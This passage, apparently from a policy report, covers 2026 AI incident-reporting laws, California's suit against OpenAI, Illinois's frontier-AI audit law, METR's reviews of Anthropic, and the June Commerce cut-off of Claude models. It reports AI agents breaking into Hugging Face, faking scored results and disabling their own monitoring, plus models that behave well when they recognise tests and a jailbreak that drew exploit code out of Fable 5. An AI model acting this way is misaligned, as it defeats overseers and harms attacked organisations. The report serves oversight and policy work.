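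| Event in 2026 | Did California's law require a report? |
| --- | --- |
| Medicare portal, June | Probably not, since the known effects were minor |
| Hugging Face, July | Not as loss of control, because nobody was hurt; arguably as deception, because agents faked results, though their target was a scoring program |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Probably not, since Anthropic reported neither injuries nor concealment |
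| OpenAI agents disabling monitoring, reported in October | Possibly, if the agents used deception and the catastrophic risk had materially increased |

These are interpretations of the definitions, and no court has ruled on them. If the New York and Illinois definitions prove as narrow, those laws might not cover a similar break-in next year either.

A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended a week before OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day, within all the deadlines except possibly the 24-hour one for emergencies, which did not apply. The deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can meet them even if it reports long after the incident happened.

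The reporting deadline would have mattered for the near misses. If the law had covered the compromise that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to a regulator by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July. Even the faster report might have achieved little, because OpenAI's own responders had not understood how serious the compromise was. A regulator that had also received the reports from May and June would have had a better chance of seeing the pattern.

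Fast reports are often wrong or incomplete. A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and the finding about their motive did not come until late August. Regulators could therefore ask for a short first report, followed by corrections. The law should also require a developer to tell the organisation its system attacked. California's SB 53 requires reports only to a state office, although data breach laws may require the developer to notify the organisation too.

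The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. That could produce a lot of paperwork. To limit this, a regulator might ask for quick reports only when an agent reaches an outside system without permission or interferes with its own monitoring, and for a regular summary of everything else.

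### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two older, more general laws, on unfair business practices and public nuisances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its tests properly and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

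OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic's incidents support the claim that other labs share the problem, but they do not rebut the complaint about ignored warnings. OpenAI itself has said that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

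California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the orders may well matter more than the penalties.

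According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these numbers, and part of the gap may depend on what counts as losing control. Forkast reports that sixteen other states, led by Iowa, have warned OpenAI to preserve its records or risk sanctions.

The lawsuit could make other companies more reluctant to publish near misses, since a prosecutor may use the reports as evidence. Legal protection for prompt and complete reports would reduce that reluctance, provided it did not also excuse the failures they describe. Leaving disclosure to the companies can also keep the public uninformed. If the state's figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the incidents until investigators asked.

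## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

The reporting laws of 2026 depend on what AI companies notice and choose to disclose. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will add an outside check by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Latham & Watkins found no similar audit requirement in California or New York law.

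The auditor will check whether a company complies with the law's framework rules and follows its own published safety framework. It is harder to judge whether that framework is good and whether the company's models are safe. METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the OpenAI break-in, has tried to judge both for Anthropic in a series of reviews.

### Which companies Illinois covers

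The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, must meet the framework and audit requirements. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train an equally powerful model and have far fewer duties, mainly to provide a short report when it releases the model and to report serious incidents promptly.

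These tests would be harder for a company to evade than New York City's test for hiring software, which depends on how much weight an employer gives a score. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a training run of this size results in very large bills for chips and electricity. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state's emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Because only a few very large companies would be on the list, a missing one would be easy to notice.

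The framework and audit cover only catastrophic risk, so an auditor has no duty to check for harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. The law defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

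### What a safety framework must contain

From 1 January 2028 a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has crossed them
- reduces the risk when a model does cross one, and reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the measures against them
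- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model getting around oversight

The framework must also cover technical standards, internal governance and the company's reasons for updating it. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

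The law lets each company set its own thresholds. One developer might call a model dangerous once it can help an expert attack a power grid, and another only once it can carry out the attack alone. Both comply, because both have described an approach. A developer that finds its threshold inconvenient can raise it and then follow the new one, though it must publish the change and its reasons within a month.

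Large developers will already have some groundwork in place in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws.

### How the yearly audit works

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists.

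Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published under the law. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare a test result from March with a decision from June.

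The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied. If there are material deviations, the auditor describes and explains them and gives any recommendations for improvement. The report also assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. It must disclose the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

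Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state also gets the redacted copy, and the audit provisions do not oblige the company to hand over an unredacted one. However, the law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

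A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue. A company commits a violation if it fails to have an audit or fails to follow its own framework, so an auditor who reports a material deviation gives the attorney general evidence for a case. This liability also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to test a model "regularly" is harder to break than a promise to test it within 14 days of the end of training, which an auditor can easily check.

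### Compliance, adequacy and safety

Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will give a new model 50 hacking tasks before using it internally. The framework also says that if the model solves more than 20, staff will monitor every session in which it runs. An auditor could ask three questions about this commitment.

| Question | What the auditor would look for | Does the Illinois audit reach it? |
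| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company follow its framework? | Whether staff ran all 50 tasks, and whether monitoring began once the model had solved 23 | Yes |
| Is the framework adequate? | Whether 20 is a sensible limit, and whether the monitor can catch a model that hides what it is doing | In part, through the assessment of internal controls |
| Is the model safe? | Whether this model could contribute to a catastrophe, given everything known about it | No |

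An auditor can assess whether a company followed its safety framework, whether that framework is adequate, and whether the company's model is safe. A company could fully comply with an ineffective framework, or breach a strict one by filing a form late for a harmless model. Auditors can determine compliance largely from records, but assessing the framework's adequacy and the model's safety requires judgements on which experts disagree.

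Some of those experts doubt that anyone is ready to make such judgements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra does not oppose outside scrutiny, and was one of the three researchers who investigated the OpenAI break-in.

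The Illinois law partly answers the objection by requiring companies to publish commitments that an auditor can check. But a passed audit could easily mislead the public. "Company X passes its independent AI safety audit" would be a natural headline, but it would mean only that the company had substantially complied with rules that let it set its own thresholds.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

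Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout their behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

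In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". An auditor in Illinois should see much more, because the law gives auditors access to the materials needed for the audit, not just the company's account of them.

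The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

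If auditors judge a model safe because it is too weak to be dangerous, each new model needs a new assessment, and the argument eventually stops working as models get stronger. A finding that a model is safe because its training and safeguards work might carry over to a somewhat stronger model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had left out of its public report. Readers can't check METR's judgment on this point because they can't see those examples.

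Such reviews can have some effect without legal force. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk from AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Alongside the original review, METR then published an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.

### The pace of research and the missing evidence

In November METR published two more documents on the automation of AI research, this time with much better access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and Anthropic researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

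The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public.

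The public sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the company's admission that the true value might be on the other side of the threshold. Cruise's briefings similarly left out the dragging, though far more was at stake in that case. METR's own figures are too rough to settle which side of the threshold is correct. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The fault was therefore that the company sounded too certain about a number nobody knew well, and METR could identify this only because it had read the private version. The Illinois law lets auditors make the same kind of comparison. It also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made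 them reasonably and in good faith.

The uncertainty also matters for compliance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. An auditor who checks only that the company made and recorded such a loose estimate learns very little about whether the threshold has been met.

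Outside readers can check less of an audit's evidence than the auditor can. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a real concern, since anyone worried about the speed of AI research should not want to publish ways to accelerate it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it.

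METR published its assessment of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. A yearly audit would be even further behind.

### What a sample of records can prove

Even an auditor with full access can read only a fraction of a developer's records. If the auditor picks 59 at random and finds no failures, this supports the claim that fewer than 5 percent of all the records contain one. The reason is that if exactly 5 percent did, each record would have a 95 percent chance of being clean, and the chance of drawing 59 clean ones in a row would be

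0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, or about 4.9 percent

A result that lucky is unlikely enough for the auditor to reject a failure rate of 5 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level. One failure in the sample changes the sum, and the auditor would then need 93 records with no second failure to support the same claim. Lower limits take far more reading:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean records needed | Reading time at ten minutes each |
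| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 in 100 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 500,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person nearly 280 years. A failure rate of one in a thousand isn't reassuring for a company whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, because it allows 10,000 failures a day.

An auditor would need to examine far more than a few thousand transcripts to have a good chance of finding rare incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its own models and found four incidents. If each incident took up a single transcript, an auditor who read 3,000 at random would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of seeing any of them.

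The set of transcripts that Anthropic searched was also incomplete. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI-assisted search that assembled this set had missed some transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The fourth incident was among them, so no sample drawn from the original 141,000 could have included it. Auditors therefore need to establish that the list of transcripts is complete before they sample from it, for example by comparing it with billing records or network logs.

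In its wider search, Anthropic filtered transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Using a model is probably the only practical way to review that many transcripts, but the model may overlook misconduct that it would treat as acceptable in its own behavior. OpenAI's model showed a similar weakness when it reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts.

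Hidden failures are even harder to rule out, because the arithmetic holds only if the auditor recognises a failure on reading it. If an agent disguises its misconduct so well that reviewers notice only one case in ten, they need almost 600 records without a visible failure to rule out a true rate of 5 percent. They also need a separate test with planted failures to measure how often they notice disguised misconduct.

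No number of test records is enough if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it will produce 3,000 clean results as easily as 59. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra makes the related point that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. In both cases the tests share one flaw, so repeating them adds no independent evidence about how the model behaves outside them.

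Auditors can find more failures by looking where problems are most likely, such as in sessions where an agent used a password or touched its own monitoring. They also need a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate, which a targeted search cannot give. Employees may know where to look, and one engineer who remembers a strange result could help an auditor more than another thousand random records. The Illinois law protects staff responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on what the company has done.

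### Other ways to organise outside checks

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Later drafts call these bodies independent verification organisations. Developers would apply voluntarily, and a certificate would help them defend against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Each organisation would set standards for managing risk, so it could judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois audit mostly does not do. But if several organisations competed for customers, developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient, and a weak certificate might then strengthen a developer's legal defence against a victim. The state would have to monitor the organisations closely and withdraw its approval from bad ones.

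In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. The register would help a company or regulator find out that an auditor had, for instance, once tested hiring software on random numbers, as happened under New York City's law, but it would not make auditors competent. It would work easily alongside the Illinois audit, which depends on the auditor's competence but has no licensing scheme to establish it.

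Under a third model, outside evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. An embedded team could notice within a week a problem that a yearly audit would find months later, which matters more as development speeds up.

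Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company that invited its evaluators can dismiss them after an unwelcome finding, which a bank cannot do to its examiners. A federal law could remove this difference by giving government examiners a right of entry, access to unredacted records and the power to order corrections.

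Federal action could also weaken state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The Illinois law allows companies to comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Congress could override the state law without meeting that condition. Before signing the law, Pritzker said Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

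### Independence, shortages, secrecy and cost

The ban on result-dependent fees removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. The company still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who reports material deviations may lose the contract without anyone breaking the law. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose them.

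Auditors can also have non-financial ties to developers. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from reviewing Anthropic by the standards of financial auditing. The Illinois rule on independence covers only financial interests, although auditors must disclose other conflicts in their report. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence and published the criticism, which is some evidence of its independence. It also disclosed these ties itself, and much of Gyges's argument relies on that disclosure.

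Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would leave few people who understand the work. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the role. The shortage is less severe for a compliance audit, because ordinary auditors can check dates, approvals and the powers of senior staff, and call in specialists for the technical parts. Few companies are large enough to need an audit. Fewer people can judge whether a framework is adequate, which is a practical reason for Illinois to have started with compliance.

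The public cannot see every detail of how a company trains its models, but a few officials with secure facilities could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the redactions hid anything that changed its conclusions. This would partly remedy the secrecy. METR secured the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, but the Illinois law gives state officials no such role.

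Cost is a weak objection to auditing companies of this size, but the penalties have a flaw: a developer could pay less by skipping an audit than by having one. An audit that takes 12 people 80 working days each, at $1,500 per person per day, would cost $1.44 million, which is less than 0.3 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A developer with no earlier violation would pay at most $1 million for skipping its first audit.

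## The 2026 cut-off of Anthropic models and the need for backup plans

An auditor can report a weak safeguard but cannot take the model out of use. A government order can have that effect. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

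Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so few customers depended on them yet. A similar order against a model that banks or hospitals had relied on for a year would do much more damage unless they had planned for it.

### The order and its legal basis

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the order threatened criminal and civil penalties.

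Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

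Probably neither power covers ordinary use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised three times that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a judge may never settle the question.

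### The stated risk and the end of the order

The letter did not specify the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every weaker model Anthropic tested could do the same exploit task.

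S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler also said that no review by other departments was required. The letter contained no such evaluation. Anthropic's tests point the other way, but the company had an obvious interest in the result.

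On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

Four members of the House had asked in a letter on 18 June what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lutnick's public explanation cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Another developer could not tell from this explanation what it would have to fix.

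### What customers lost

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the suspension on its status page about three and a half hours later, according to a log copied by IsDown (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Notion, which makes workplace software, moved its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records an interruption of 18 days and 19 hours, with a severity of "minor".

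The most dramatic account comes from the customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that a company cannot regain a position it loses in such a fast-moving market. That is possible, but Legion was trying to persuade a court, and it had managed without Fable 5 until 9 June.

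Beyond this, there are few public figures on missed work or lost sales. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them had barely tried it. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most large companies had not yet meaningfully built it into their work. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well businesses would cope with losing a model they depend on. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

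### A continuity plan for an insurer

Suppose a European insurer uses Fable 5 to read 600 home insurance claims a day and send each to the right team. Forty of the claims come from people who cannot live in their homes.

The insurer's continuity plan starts with an inventory of every task that depends on the model, including those that use it through another company's product. Managers will remember the claims software but may overlook a call-centre tool whose supplier buys the same model from Anthropic. They then rank the tasks by how long each can wait, which might be an hour for emergency claims, a few days for routine ones and a month for marketing emails.

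The ranking makes a manual process practical. If an employee needs 15 minutes to read and route a claim, doing all 600 by hand takes 150 hours a day, the work of 20 people. The 40 urgent claims take only 10 hours, if the claim form has a box that lets staff find them without the model. The other 560 can wait a day. But the June cut-off lasted 12 working days, so 6,720 of these claims would pile up and take 1,680 hours to clear. The insurer therefore needs people for the first day or two and another model for a longer outage.

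The backup could be an earlier model from the same supplier, as at Notion. This costs little because the contract and most of the set-up stay the same, but it helps only if the supplier is still available. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so an agency with Opus 4.8 as its backup would have lost that too. A second supplier avoids this problem but needs its own contract, security checks and instructions.

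With either choice, the insurer should store its own copies of its claims data, its instructions to the model and a set of test claims with known answers. It should also occasionally switch off the model for an afternoon and work without it. It might discover that the second supplier allows new customers only 200 requests a day, or that the one person who understood the manual process has retired.

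The plan should also set conditions for returning to a restored model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned with a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often than before, and that some users complained of worse performance within days. The insurer should rerun its test claims before moving urgent work back, and decide beforehand what score is good enough and who approves the move.

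### Backups that fail together

Suppose the insurer's main service works 99.5 percent of the time and its backup 99 percent. The main service is down for 43.8 hours a year. If the two fail independently, the backup is also down for 1 percent of that time:

0.5% × 1% × 525,600 minutes in a year = 26 minutes

If a fifth of the main service's downtime comes from faults that also stop the backup, both services will be down together for 8.8 hours, plus about 20 minutes when they fail at the same time by coincidence.

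| Arrangement | Time a year with neither service |
| --- | --- |
| No backup | 43.8 hours |
| Independent backup, available 99% of the time | 26 minutes |
| The same backup, with a fifth of the main service's downtime shared | about 9 hours |
| A better backup, available 99.9%, with a fifth shared | about 8.8 hours |
| The original backup, with a tenth shared | about 4.8 hours |

Paying for a more reliable backup saves about 20 minutes a year. Halving the shared downtime saves more than four hours.

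Products built on the same model often go down together. Copilot and Notion come from different companies, but anyone using Fable 5 in one as a backup for Fable 5 in the other lost both on 12 June. Buying the model through Amazon's cloud service would not have helped. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Anthropic had Amazon revoke access for all users in all regions. Ordinary faults also spread across products. On 21 July, one fault affected five Anthropic products, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Nine days later, a problem at the model's supplier disrupted Fable 5 in Copilot, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026).

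Older models from the same supplier are only partly independent backups. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that several other Claude models began returning errors on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still off. IsDown logged 11 error notices for Opus 4.8 between 29 May and 17 June. Six came before the suspension, so the log doesn't show that customers moving over from Fable 5 caused the errors.

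One order can also cover two suppliers. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, another AI developer said it was initially releasing its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler later said the department has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models from companies that do not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases. A European insurer with two American suppliers therefore faces the same legal risk with both. Running a model on its own computers would avoid much of that risk, but the insurer would have to buy the hardware and might get worse results.

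Availability figures do not capture this kind of risk. Notion went without Fable 5 for 451 hours, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5 percent availability would have in ten years.

### What DORA requires of banks and insurers

EU law requires banks and insurers to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers digital services that a firm buys on an ongoing basis, a definition broad enough to include access to an AI model. Small firms have lighter duties.

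| Part of the plan | What DORA requires |
| --- | --- |
| Inventory | A record of the processes that depend on outside technology suppliers, and a register of the contracts |
| Order of priority | An analysis of what a severe disruption would do to the business, with recovery targets for each function |
| Second supplier | For critical or important functions, an assessment of whether the firm could easily replace the supplier, and of the costs and benefits of alternatives |
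| Preserved data | Backup copies, with regular tests of restoring them |
| Rehearsals | Tests of the continuity plans at least once a year |
| Leaving a supplier | For critical or important functions, a documented and tested exit plan for moving the service and data elsewhere or in-house |

DORA requires a firm to consider the risk of depending on one supplier, but not to have a second. The firm is also the first to judge which of its functions are critical or important, so an insurer that classed claims-sorting as neither could skip the exit plan until a supervisor objected.

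For critical or important functions, the contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period while the firm moves to a replacement. This is useful in a commercial dispute, but it would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving European customers, whatever their contracts required. An exit plan for an AI model should therefore work without the supplier's help.

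### The cost of backup and the loss of skills

Suppose the second supplier costs the insurer €60,000 a year in fees, testing and staff time, and each hour without any model costs €2,000. If a fifth of the downtime affects both suppliers at once, the backup saves about 35 hours a year, or €69,000, which barely covers its cost. In a 451-hour cut-off that left the backup running, it would save about €900,000. That adds €45,000 a year to the backup's value if the insurer expects one such cut-off every 20 years, but only €4,500 if it expects one every 200 years. Nobody has the data to choose between those estimates, so a manager who wants to cut the budget can choose the lower one.

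Using people as the fallback looks cheaper, but they get worse at work they no longer do. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

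The insurer could slow this loss by having staff route one day's claims by hand each month, without seeing the model's choices. This takes 150 hours of work but gives the insurer an independent check on the model's accuracy.

### When nobody can afford to stop

Dependence on a model can also make a working kill switch useless. If a model sorts a country's emergency calls and no fallback exists, ministers must weigh an uncertain danger from leaving it on against almost certain deaths from turning it off, and they will probably leave it on. Backup plans therefore matter to regulators as well as customers, because they reduce the harm of shutting a model down.

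A shutdown can usually be partial. In June the older Claude models stayed available, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 included some that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Exemptions like these make a shutdown less disruptive, but they can also leave a dangerous model running where a failure would do the most harm. Governments may also be more tempted to order unjustified shutdowns if the disruption is smaller. Limiting shutdown powers is a better way to address that risk than leaving hospitals without a fallback.

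A backup can also carry the same danger that the stop was meant to remove. Many customers could switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same software flaws and write the same exploit code. If a model is stopped because of something it can do, the fallback has to be unable to do it, and an older model may still be able to.

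## Proposed powers to order an AI shutdown

The US Commerce Department used an export rule to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it had no law made for that purpose. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Since July 2026, Newsom and members of Congress have made stronger proposals that would let officials order a shutdown.

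### California's vetoed shutdown duty

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and any modified versions of it, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use this ability and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Owners of large computing clusters would have needed a similar way to cut off customers who trained or ran such models on their machines.

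The bill did not give any official an emergency power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

The duty applied only to models the developer controlled, so it excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Without this exclusion, any company that published a large model would have broken the law, because it could not guarantee the shutdown of copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, still objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could shut down. The exclusion answers much of this objection for downloaded models, but businesses using a model through the developer's own service would have faced the risk Li described.

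Newsom's veto message focused on which models the bill covered. He argued that a small model making decisions in a hospital or power grid could be more dangerous than a large one doing routine work, so a law based on size and cost might give the public a false sense of security. He did not reject the idea of a shutdown duty in the message. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived the idea, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

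### What a shutdown can stop

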